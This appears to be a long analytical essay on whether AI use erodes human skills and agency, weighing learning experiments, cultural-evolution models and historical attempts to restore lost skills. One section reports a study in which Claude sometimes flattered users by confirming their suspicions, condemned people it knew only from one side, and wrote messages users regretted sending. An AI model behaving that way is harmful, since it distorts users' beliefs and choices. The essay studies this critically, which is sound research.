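Some people learn more with AI. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool became better writers, despite putting in less effort. In another experiment, people who only read an AI-written cover letter, with no chance to practise, did as well afterwards as people who had practised with the tool. Lira and colleagues conclude that AI can teach by giving people good examples tailored to them. They call their studies an "existence proof" that AI can improve learning, not evidence that it usually does.

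Most of the other evidence suggests that people learn if they still do the work themselves. In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the assistant.

| Main use of AI | Share of the AI group | Correct on the last three problems |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Getting hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI, who scored 77%. In the terms used for the models, replacing use did visible harm but supporting use did not. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who ignored the AI (bottom row) had the same practice as the group that never had it, yet they scored 12 points higher, presumably because confident or determined people are more likely to turn down help. Such differences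 could also explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, although all the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

In the logic puzzles, people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, but the number of times they asked did not predict improvement. An extra minute of thinking, out of 20, went with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final stage. Wu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to think for longer, and the margin of error only just excludes no effect.

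Experiments that assign people different kinds of help give stronger evidence, because people do not choose their own group. Frigerio and colleagues describe one in which people made a series of decisions with AI support. Those who got an explanation and had to decide for themselves learned from it. Those who got a recommendation made better immediate decisions but learned much less. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes a study in which students who could use AI whenever they liked learned less and practised less. It recommends signals that tell learners when to slow down and think, without giving them the answer.

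The cover letters are an exception to the rule, since people who did no work learned as much as those who practised. One possible reason is that a good cover letter displays most of the skill that went into it. A reader can see and copy how it opens, what it leaves out and how it matches the job, whereas the answer to a fraction problem does not show how to solve it. If this is right, AI does little harm to learning when the finished product shows the learner what to do, and more when it hides the important steps.

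A planning decision is somewhere in between. A trainee who read a hundred well-written AI drafts might learn to write a clear refusal, but she would not learn to notice on a site visit that the ground is wet or that a window overlooks the neighbours. Planners rely on this kind of knowledge to tell when a draft is wrong. No experiment has compared the two kinds of learning in one job, so this explanation is a guess.

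Most people in the fractions experiment used the AI to get answers when they were free to choose how to use it. A tool that withholds answers may protect skill by making users do the work, but they can switch to one that gives answers. Under payoff-biased copying, people imitate the colleague who works faster with such a tool.

### What people hand over in conversation

Someone could keep all her skills and still let an AI system make up her mind for her. *Who's in Charge?* looks for this in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

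Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't her real view. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express her opinion.

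This definition has little to do with skill. In the paper's example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, unless the lost skill was part of how she understood the world or acted on her values. The definition also does not cover whether the council takes notice of the resident's comment. The study therefore concerns individual agency and does not directly address the collective influence that people would lose through gradual disempowerment.

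A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and co-authors mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

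Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming that the government was plotting against the user, was the most common kind and occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

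About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% on health and wellness, 5% on society and culture, and less than 1% on software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which keeps the overall rate low. So the people who use AI most at work may not be those most at risk of losing their own judgement to it, and a study of programmers would probably miss the problem.

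In the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude more often agreed too warmly with what the user already suspected, and seldom invented falsehoods. In other conversations, it judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote messages for users to send word for word. Some users came back to say they regretted sending them. Signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs appeared in 0.048% of cases, and signs that it had led someone to act against their values appeared in 0.018%. Those are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that it misled them.

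### A rising trend and satisfied users

Sharma and co-authors tracked changes across more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations cannot fully explain the increase.

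The rise could have happened without Claude or its users getting worse. People who rate conversations are an unusual group, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 400 complaints about simple errors. If the model improves and the complaints halve, the total falls to 800 and the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though the 50 worrying conversations are unchanged. *Who's in Charge?* mentions this possibility, and also that users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

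Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, and to those in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that people had acted against their values or taken on judgements that were not their own. People evidently can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed, which is also why training on user approval can reward flattery.

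It is less clear that training makes the problem worse. Sharma and co-authors wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's answer-scoring models to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the scoring neither favoured such answers much nor discouraged them.

Apart from the rated conversations, all of this data comes from one week of use of one company's consumer product. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different people. The study examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether someone who asks Claude what to say to her sister does so once or every day. It also does not compare Claude's advice with human advice. A loyal friend who hears one side of a break-up will often call the other person toxic too, and nobody knows whether the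 people who asked Claude would otherwise have asked a friend, a therapist or no one. Sharma and co-authors have published their prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own data.

### Accepting answers without checking them

Users rarely argued with Claude in the conversations that raised concern. They asked for moral verdicts and mostly accepted them. They pushed back somewhat more often when Claude told them what to do. In the fractions experiment, too, most people who had AI simply took its answers.

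Accepting an answer is not always a failure of judgement, though. The assistants in the fraction and puzzle experiments had the correct solutions, so checking them would have wasted time. Those experiments can show that people think less when they have help, but not whether they would have caught a mistake. To test that, researchers have to mix wrong answers in with right ones, as Casner and colleagues did when they made instruments fail in the flight simulator.

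The most useful version of this test for the planning office would use the office's own work. Experimenters could plant an error in one of every fifty AI drafts and record how often planners found it. This would measure more directly than a general test of drafting skill whether planners can still judge what the system produces, which is the first of the five questions about dependence.

### How far the evidence reaches

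Supporting the coevolution argument requires evidence at five levels, from one person's performance up to the influence people have over their society. Almost all the studies are at the first two levels.

| What the argument needs | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| An effect during use or just after it | Good. Liu and colleagues found it in randomised experiments | The same tests a day, a week and a month later |
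| A lasting loss of skill | Mixed. Budzyń and colleagues found a fall during AI use, but Pedersen and colleagues found none after it | Repeated unaided tests linked to records of AI use |
| Transmission to other people | None from these studies | Unaided tests of trainees whose teachers use AI to different degrees |
| A changed institution | Fewer young people in exposed jobs, for disputed reasons | Records of training posts, exams and deadlines as organisations adopt AI at different times |
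| Reduced influence | Indirect, from people's own accounts and from conversations | How often people manage to overturn a decision or change a rule |

The gap in the third row matters most, because premise 2 depends on it. None of these experiments followed anyone's colleagues, pupils or replacements. The hiring figures cover successors, but they measure how many young people have jobs, not what they can do.

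The changes in the rows also need to be causally linked. A study could find that planners lost skill and that councils cut training posts, but dull software could have caused the first and a tight budget the second. For the argument to hold, the loss of skill must make the office more reliant on AI, and that reliance must make it harder for people to object. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same organisations at several levels for years.

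### Measuring skill over time

Suppose 40 councils agree to introduce the same AI system in a random order over four years. Every six months, each planner writes two decisions without AI, and experienced planners from elsewhere mark them without knowing who wrote them or when. The software records how much of each planner's ordinary work the AI does. Because the order is random, councils still waiting can be fairly compared with those that have started. The researchers also record each council's deadlines and trainee posts, and how often residents win appeals.

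The tests could distort the results, since writing two unaided decisions every six months is practice. One solution is to test some planners every time and others only at the end. If those who took only the final test did worse, regular testing had helped the others keep their skills. Researchers would also have to track who left, because if the planners who disliked the AI resigned, average skill could fall even though no individual planner had become less skilled.

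Some councils should then switch the system off for a few months. Tests on the day of the switch and every few weeks afterwards would measure how quickly people relearn, which is very important in Lambiotte's model. The tests would also distinguish lost attention, which ought to return within days, from lost ability. To apply Frigerio and colleagues' model, researchers would also need to know how often each person switches between working with and without AI.

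Gradual losses are hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 800 colonoscopies before AI and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detecting a fall to 26.4% takes nearly 8,000 of each, and more if some doctors are much better than others. But a two-point fall every year would halve the rate in about seven years.

Only routine records are likely to be large enough to track doctors' unaided skill over time. Norway already has a national register of endoscopy quality, which supplied the data for the trial by Pedersen and colleagues. If such a register also recorded whether AI was on during each examination, and hospitals left it off on a few random days each month, researchers could follow each doctor's unaided detection rate for a whole career.

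## Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

Nearly all studies of AI use measure individuals. The coevolution argument moves from individuals to whole societies by treating habits as things that evolve, a step critics have disputed since long before chatbots existed. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, doubts that a single Darwinian theory of culture is possible, because some cultural change resembles genetic evolution much more closely than other cultural change does. So we have to check each objection against the specific habits the coevolution argument relies on.

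### Habits that people rebuild

A child inherits a nearly exact copy of each gene, but someone retelling *Cinderella* rarely repeats it word for word. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people mostly reconstruct what they learn, and that the story survives because narrators keep arriving at the same memorable parts, such as the pumpkin coach. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber give the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes, where faithful copying would have preserved it (*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, 2014). Cultural attraction is their term for the tendency of such reconstructions to converge on a few forms, called attractors.

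Asking AI for whole answers could be an attractor, a habit people drift toward even if they learned a different one from others. A new planner might learn from a careful colleague to ask only for hints, then ask for a whole draft on her first busy afternoon. Most people in the fractions experiment used the assistant to get answers, even though they had nobody to imitate.

If so, the copying models may overestimate lock-in. Suppose that each month 20% of the planners who ask for hints start asking for whole drafts instead, and 5% of those who ask for whole drafts switch to asking for hints.

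| Month | Share asking for whole drafts, starting from 10% | Share asking for whole drafts, starting from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 95% |
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 76% | 81% |
| Eventually | 80% | 80% |

Both offices reach the same share regardless of their history, so there is only one stable state. If the supplier made hints the default and this swapped the two rates, the share would fall to 20% without passing a tipping point. Lock-in would return if lost skill changed the rates, for instance because planners who can't draft have no use for a hint.

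The best reply to Sperber is that selection can work on habits even when people copy them inaccurately. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd built a model in which people's ideas drift towards one of two attractors, but learners slightly prefer teachers near one of them. That preference decided the outcome however strong the other attractor was. Claidière and Sperber answered that the model put the favoured idea exactly on an attractor and never let anyone escape from one. Without those assumptions, both the attractors and the preference for certain teachers affect the outcome. If planners in the office example also copied each other every month, and were one and a half times as likely to copy someone who asks for hints, the share asking for whole drafts would settle at 50% instead of 80%.

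In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) conclude that the copying and reconstruction accounts of culture differ mainly in emphasis, and that experiments should determine the balance between the two processes. They knew of only one experiment that had compared the two directly, using stories with more and less disgusting content. When people retold the stories from memory, the disgusting parts survived better. When people instead chose which stories to pass on unaltered, the less disgusting material disappeared completely.

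Whether a habit is copied faithfully also depends on how finely we describe it. The habit of using AI for drafting can pass from one planner to another intact, even though the exact wording of the requests changes every time. The models of copying only require the broad habit to be passed on. The objection hardly applies to AI systems themselves, because a developer can copy a model's files exactly.

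An AI system can also make people's habits converge, and even a weak bias can be enough. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things and ended up with similar systems, although individuals differed considerably. If thousands of planners start from drafts by one model, a slight bias in that model could make their plans converge too, and its developer could change what they converge on with an update.

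### Changing a habit on purpose

Genetic mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, but people often change a habit because they have thought of a better one. Boyd and Richerson call this guided variation. People alter a habit in a particular direction, through trial and error or reasoning, and others then learn the altered version. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain that this is not selection and doesn't require existing variety. If all twelve planners approve drafts without reading them, selection can't change the habit because there are no alternatives to it, but all twelve could still start reading drafts in the same week after losing an embarrassing appeal.

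Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that we don't need selection to explain how practices become well suited to their purpose. This is a serious problem for the models of Frigerio and Lambiotte, in which nobody thinks ahead. A profession that noticed its skills fading could respond long before it reached a tipping point.

People guide their habits towards results they can see. A planner notices within a day that a new way of working is faster, but she may never learn that it kept a trainee from picking something up. Dog breeders deliberately gave bulldogs flat faces and unintentionally gave them breathing problems too. Even with a perfect understanding of skill loss, Caosun and Aral's manager still chooses it. Guided variation therefore speeds up change in whatever direction people are trying to go, whether towards more reliance on AI or less.

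### Decisions that have authors

Companies design AI products, set their prices and advertise them, and employers decide who must use them. Describing AI adoption as evolution can obscure these decisions. Disempowerment could happen "without anyone intending it" in the sense that nobody wanted the final result, but that wouldn't mean nobody was responsible.

In the planning office, every important step was somebody's decision.

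| Decision | Who made it | What they wanted | What they could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer whole drafts by default | The supplier's product team | More use and more renewals | Planners would practise less |
| Set a two-week deadline | Councillors | Faster answers for residents | Nobody could go back to drafting by hand |
| Stop hiring trainees | The head of the office | Lower costs | There would be no successors |
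| Approve drafts unread | Individual planners | Less work | Mistakes would get through |

Leaded petrol is a useful precedent. The companies that began selling it in the 1920s wanted engines to run smoothly and did not intend to poison children. But workers who made the additive died in 1924, and doctors warned at the time that exhaust fumes could harm the public. Drivers bought the fuel for sensible reasons, so one could describe its use as a habit that spread because it benefited them. That description would leave out the people who heard the warnings and kept selling it. Governments eventually banned the fuel for cars country by country, and Algeria, the last to sell it, stopped in 2021.

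Defenders of the evolutionary account can answer that whoever made a decision may have had little choice. If offering hints by default would have lost a supplier its customers within a year, blaming its product team for not doing so explains very little, since another company's product would have taken its place. This counterfactual can sometimes be checked by looking at whether suppliers that did offer hints by default survived. If they did, competition is a poor excuse. If they failed, responsibility moves to whoever could have set a rule for the whole market.

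Ignorance is also becoming a weaker defence. Courts often hold people liable for harm they didn't intend but should have foreseen, and a company that has read the research on skill loss can foresee more than it could in 2022.

### Fitness defined after the fact

Saying that AI drafting spread because it was fitter than hand drafting explains nothing if the only evidence of its fitness is that it spread. The same explanation would fit the opposite outcome. The biologist David Sloan Wilson made this point about Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, arguing that calling its opening notes a powerful cultural item only because they are common gives us no insight. Gabora (2011) goes further and rejects natural selection as a framework for culture. She argues, among other things, that biologists measure an organism's fitness by its offspring in the next generation, but ideas have no clear generations, since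 one that seemed dead can come back into use.

In *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, Ramsey and De Block (2015) defend the concept of cultural fitness. In reply to Gabora, they argue that we can measure how common a habit becomes over a fixed period instead of counting generations, as biologists already do for species whose generations overlap. They also point out that biologists still argue about how to define biological fitness, and nobody takes this as a reason to give up evolutionary biology.

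Fitness is not a circular idea if it means a tendency to spread, which can differ from how much a habit actually spreads. If, in each of ten meetings between planners, the fitter habit has a 60% chance of winning the other person over and the less fit one has a 40% chance, the less fit habit will still win most of the meetings about one time in six. The claim that a habit is fitter can therefore be wrong even if that habit spread more this time.

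To use this idea without circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure the tendency before they knew the result. They could record in January how many minutes each of several ways of using AI saves and how many errors it causes, predict which will be common by December, and then count how often each is used. Much writing on gradual disempowerment skips this step and says that competition favoured whatever happened, whether firms drop their junior staff or keep them. Because that explanation fits either result, it doesn't support premise 3.

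### Genes are far too slow

Some versions of this worry go beyond habits and suggest that people will evolve to be less capable. The arithmetic rules this out on any timescale that matters for AI. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, gives the standard formula, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the average of those who become parents, weighted by how many children they have, lies from the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of the differences between people that comes from genes they can pass on. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. (The formula assumes that the parents' genetic values follow a bell curve.)

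Genetic selection would change mental skills slowly. Suppose a skill has a heritability of 0.3, and people who are worse at it have slightly more children, so that parents, weighted by their number of children, average 0.05 standard deviations below the population mean. The average skill then falls by 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015 standard deviations, per generation. Over ten generations, or 250 to 300 years, the loss is 0.15 standard deviations, which is a little over two points on a test scaled like an IQ test, with a standard deviation of 15. The loss over the next 30 years would be about a fifth of a point. A person who stops practising can lose far more in a few months. Nobody has shown that using AI affects how many children people have in this way.

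The example probably overstates how fast human genes change. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from 15,836 ancient people to measure the speed of this change. In one of its strongest results, a genetic score for light skin rose by 1.80 standard deviations over 10,000 years, or about 0.005 per generation. The score that predicts intelligence-test results today rose by 0.74, or about 0.002 per generation, mostly before 2,000 years ago. These are standard deviations of the genetic score, not of the trait, and nobody knows what the same genes did for people who had no schools or tests. The direction of selection can also change. In Iceland over the last century, selection acted against the genes that predict more years of schooling.

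Culture changes faster than biology, but the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* found that both appear to change faster when measured over shorter periods, so it is unfair to compare changes in software over a decade with genetic changes over ten millennia. Culture was still significantly faster after correcting for this.

Even if human brains shrank over thousands of years, that gives no reason to expect a similar change within a career. People sometimes cite the shrinkage as evidence that relying on others has already made humans less able, but it is disputed. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues proposed that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by the group, much as ants do. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene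 drive a reduction in brain size?*, reanalysed the data and found no such change. Only 23 of the 987 skulls came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and those came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. DeSilva's team has since defended its result.

### Attempts to go back

Premise 5 is that nothing reverses the process in time. Since people can change their habits on purpose, the fairest test is to look at cases where they tried to limit a tool or recover what it had replaced.

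The US Naval Academy taught midshipmen to navigate by the stars for more than a century. It stopped in 1998, three years after GPS became fully operational and could give a ship's position to within feet, and resumed in 2015. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, reports that the motive was the risk of a cyber-attack. Ryan Rogers, an officer who taught navigation there, said computers are great but "there's no backup". According to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), the wider Navy had also gone about ten years without teaching the subject, so new lieutenants had never learned it. Training for ships' navigators returned in 2011, but in 2015 officials were still rebuilding the course for enlisted sailors.

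The Academy's new teaching lasted only three hours. The U.S. Navy describes it as "familiarization" within an existing course, with slides, homework and tests. One person quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* said that the classes teach the theory very well, but that you could spend a whole year of class trying to learn to use a sextant in practice. Michigan Public (2016) mentions a Navy ship that ran aground partly because of problems with electronic navigation, but celestial navigation would not reliably keep a ship off a reef, because even a skilled navigator may be several miles out. Most midshipmen came away with an understanding of the method and a starting point for relearning it.

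The Navy could do this because the skill had survived elsewhere. International rules require merchant ships' officers to show that they can fix a position by the stars, so there were still teachers and textbooks.

Two airliner crashes in 2009, one near Buffalo and one over the Atlantic, killed 278 people. In both, the crew mishandled the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. The crashes prompted the US Congress to demand better training, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that by 2019 airline pilots train in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. It estimated that this would cost the industry about $270–350 million. The FAA also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights, but didn't require it. In 2016 a government inspector found that the agency did not know how often they did. Pilots,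 who never lost the authority to switch the automation off, now rehearse emergencies more, but nobody knows whether their everyday skill has recovered.

Schools have mostly tried to recover pupils' attention. In 2018, France banned phones in schools for pupils up to about 15, and many other governments followed, citing distraction and bullying. The main drawback is the time teachers spend enforcing the rule. A study of English schools found that test scores rose slightly after bans, mainly among the weakest pupils, but a similar Swedish study found no effect. Restrictions on AI have been less stable. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the policy about four months later. The block had never applied at home, where pupils did their homework. AI restrictions are easier to enforce during in-person exams on paper, and many universities have gone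 back to them.

The Old Order Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, decide together which technologies to accept. Some families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Around 1910 the church told them to take the phones out because it feared they would lead to more gossip and fewer visits. It later allowed shared phones in sheds outside the home. The rule made life less convenient for members and contributed to a split in which some families left for a more permissive church. But the community kept control over how it used the telephone, and the Amish have not died out for lack of technology. Their population roughly doubles every twenty years.

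The Amish case fits the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, in which a slower habit survived only when groups copied very little from outsiders. The Amish protect their collective agency partly by limiting what individuals may do. Baptised members who break the rules risk being shunned, and children normally leave school at about 14. Few societies would accept such strong boundaries.

| Case | Who could impose the rule | What prompted it | Did skill or control return? |
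|---|---|---|---|
| Star navigation | The Navy | Fear of cyber-attack | Basic knowledge did, but little practical skill |
| Manual flying | Congress and the FAA | Fatal crashes | Emergency practice did; everyday skill is unknown |
| Phones in schools | Governments and head teachers | Distraction and bullying | Control of lessons did; effects on learning are mixed |
| ChatGPT in New York schools | The school system | Worries about learning and accuracy | No, because pupils could use it elsewhere |
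| Amish telephones | The church | Fear of weaker community life | Control did |

### What made going back possible

In the cases that worked, a single body could set rules for everyone. An airline that trained its pilots more than its rivals did would have had higher costs, but a rule for all airlines removed most of that disadvantage. Professional regulators could do the same for planners or doctors. This would be harder where the work can move to another country or, as in New York, to the user's home.

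The people in charge could also point to a specific danger, a crash. Gradual loss of skill in an office has no equivalent, though a long AI outage might serve as one if it came while some people could still take over.

The Navy could still relearn the skill after seventeen years because merchant sailors had kept it. Almost every profession that uses AI today also has people who can work without it, because most of its members trained that way. If that training stops, fewer people will have those skills each year. If planning offices everywhere adopted AI at the same time, there might be no outside group left to relearn them from.

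Finally, the Navy and the airlines kept relying on GPS and autopilots but paid for training in manual methods as a backup, which is much cheaper than giving the tools up. Planning offices could do the same by having each planner draft a few cases a month by hand. But a backup protects people's influence only if it is good enough to make refusing the tool a realistic option, and three hours of training in star navigation would not let the Navy do without GPS for long.

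These cases are weak evidence about how often people succeed in going back, since reversals that happened are easier to find than those nobody attempted. But they do show that premise 5 has exceptions, and they suggest that it is more likely to be true later than now.

### How AI differs from earlier tools

AI can take over judgement as well as execution. GPS shows a captain where the ship is, but she still decides where to go. An AI system in a planning office can draft the refusal of an application and also advise whether to refuse it. An office that relies on the system for both loses the means to notice a bad decision.

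AI also improves within months. A sextant was as useful in 2015 as in 1998, so the Navy was trying to return to a fixed standard. Suppose a fully skilled planner without AI does 60% as much work as a colleague with it, and AI-assisted output rises by 30% a year. If she loses her skill and takes two years to recover it, she will then do only about 36% as much as her colleague.

An AI provider usually stays in control after the sale. The maker of an abacus can't change how it works once you own it, but a company that runs an AI system on its own computers can raise the price, alter the answers or withdraw the product. One update may shift the habits of millions of people. The US government has similar power over GPS, and navigating by the stars is a good backup partly because no one controls them. An office can reduce this danger by running its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone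 may download. Nobody could then change the tool remotely, but the office would still lack the ability to judge the tool's work.

Unlike the earlier tools, AI can teach the skill it replaces. Satellite navigation can't explain how to read the landscape, but an AI system can set a trainee an old case, criticise her draft and explain the rule she missed. In Lambiotte's model, how fast people relearn a skill determines whether a population can return to unaided work. If AI tutoring doubled that speed, it could undo much of the damage from a shortage of human teachers. Most of the bistability in the copying models would then be less worrying.

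This is probably the best reason to think the danger is smaller than history suggests. But a planner who learned to judge drafts from the same system that writes them may share its mistakes. She could check the system against site visits, old appeal decisions and teachers from other offices.

People can also instruct an AI system to give less help, which they can't do with a calculator. A council could tell its system to ask for the planner's own view before showing a draft, or to give only hints on one case in ten. This works only if the supplier supports it and planners don't get their answers from another system, so it requires the same kind of authority as the other reversals. But it is very easy to try, and it could preserve skill without a return to drafting by hand.

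Which side matters more depends on who controls the settings and what they want. The features that make AI a good tutor also make it good at doing the work for the user, which a busy user will usually prefer.

### Predictions that could separate the two accounts

A simpler explanation leaves out evolution. Each person weighs the benefits and drawbacks of AI and decides whether to use it, and society is the sum of those choices. This can explain why AI use rises, why people lose skills, and even why they are slow to return to working without AI, since someone who has lost a skill has good reason to keep using AI. It also overlaps with ordinary economics. The evolutionary account is justified only if it predicts something that individual choice does not, and the best people to test it on are newcomers, who have no AI habits or lost skills of their own.

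| Test | If people simply choose for themselves | If they copy others and inherit conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Seat newcomers at random beside successful AI users or successful unaided workers, and tell them all the true costs and benefits | Both groups use AI equally | Newcomers take up the habits of the people beside them |
| Let some offices, chosen at random, have cheap AI for two years, then give all offices the same prices, software, budgets and deadlines | New recruits use AI equally in both | Recruits use it more where their predecessors did |
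| Give similar but isolated offices the same tools, varying how many people use them at first | They settle at similar levels of use | Some settle at high use and others at low use, depending on where they started |

The third test needs careful interpretation because cultural attraction also predicts that isolated offices will end up alike. That result would be evidence against the copying models and their tipping points, but it wouldn't show that people had chosen wisely.

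Another clue is whether people copy habits that do nothing. If a highly paid planner always begins her requests with a pointless phrase, newcomers who copy her without knowing what makes her successful would pick it up, while those who judge each habit for themselves would have no reason to. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a related clue from archaeology. Prehistoric arrowheads from Nevada came in a few uniform types, while those from California varied more. The proposed explanation is that hunters in Nevada copied successful hunters while those in California adjusted their designs by trial and error, and a later experiment produced similar patterns. Researchers could look for the same difference in how people use AI, but they would need to study choices the software leaves open, since a default setting would also make people's use look alike.

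The seating test could be fairly small. If 60% of the newcomers seated beside AI users started using AI, compared with 40% of the others, a trial with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more people if newcomers in the same office influenced each other. A well-run trial that found no difference would be evidence against the copying models. Premise 2 could still be true, because even a newcomer who copies nobody has to meet the two-week deadline.
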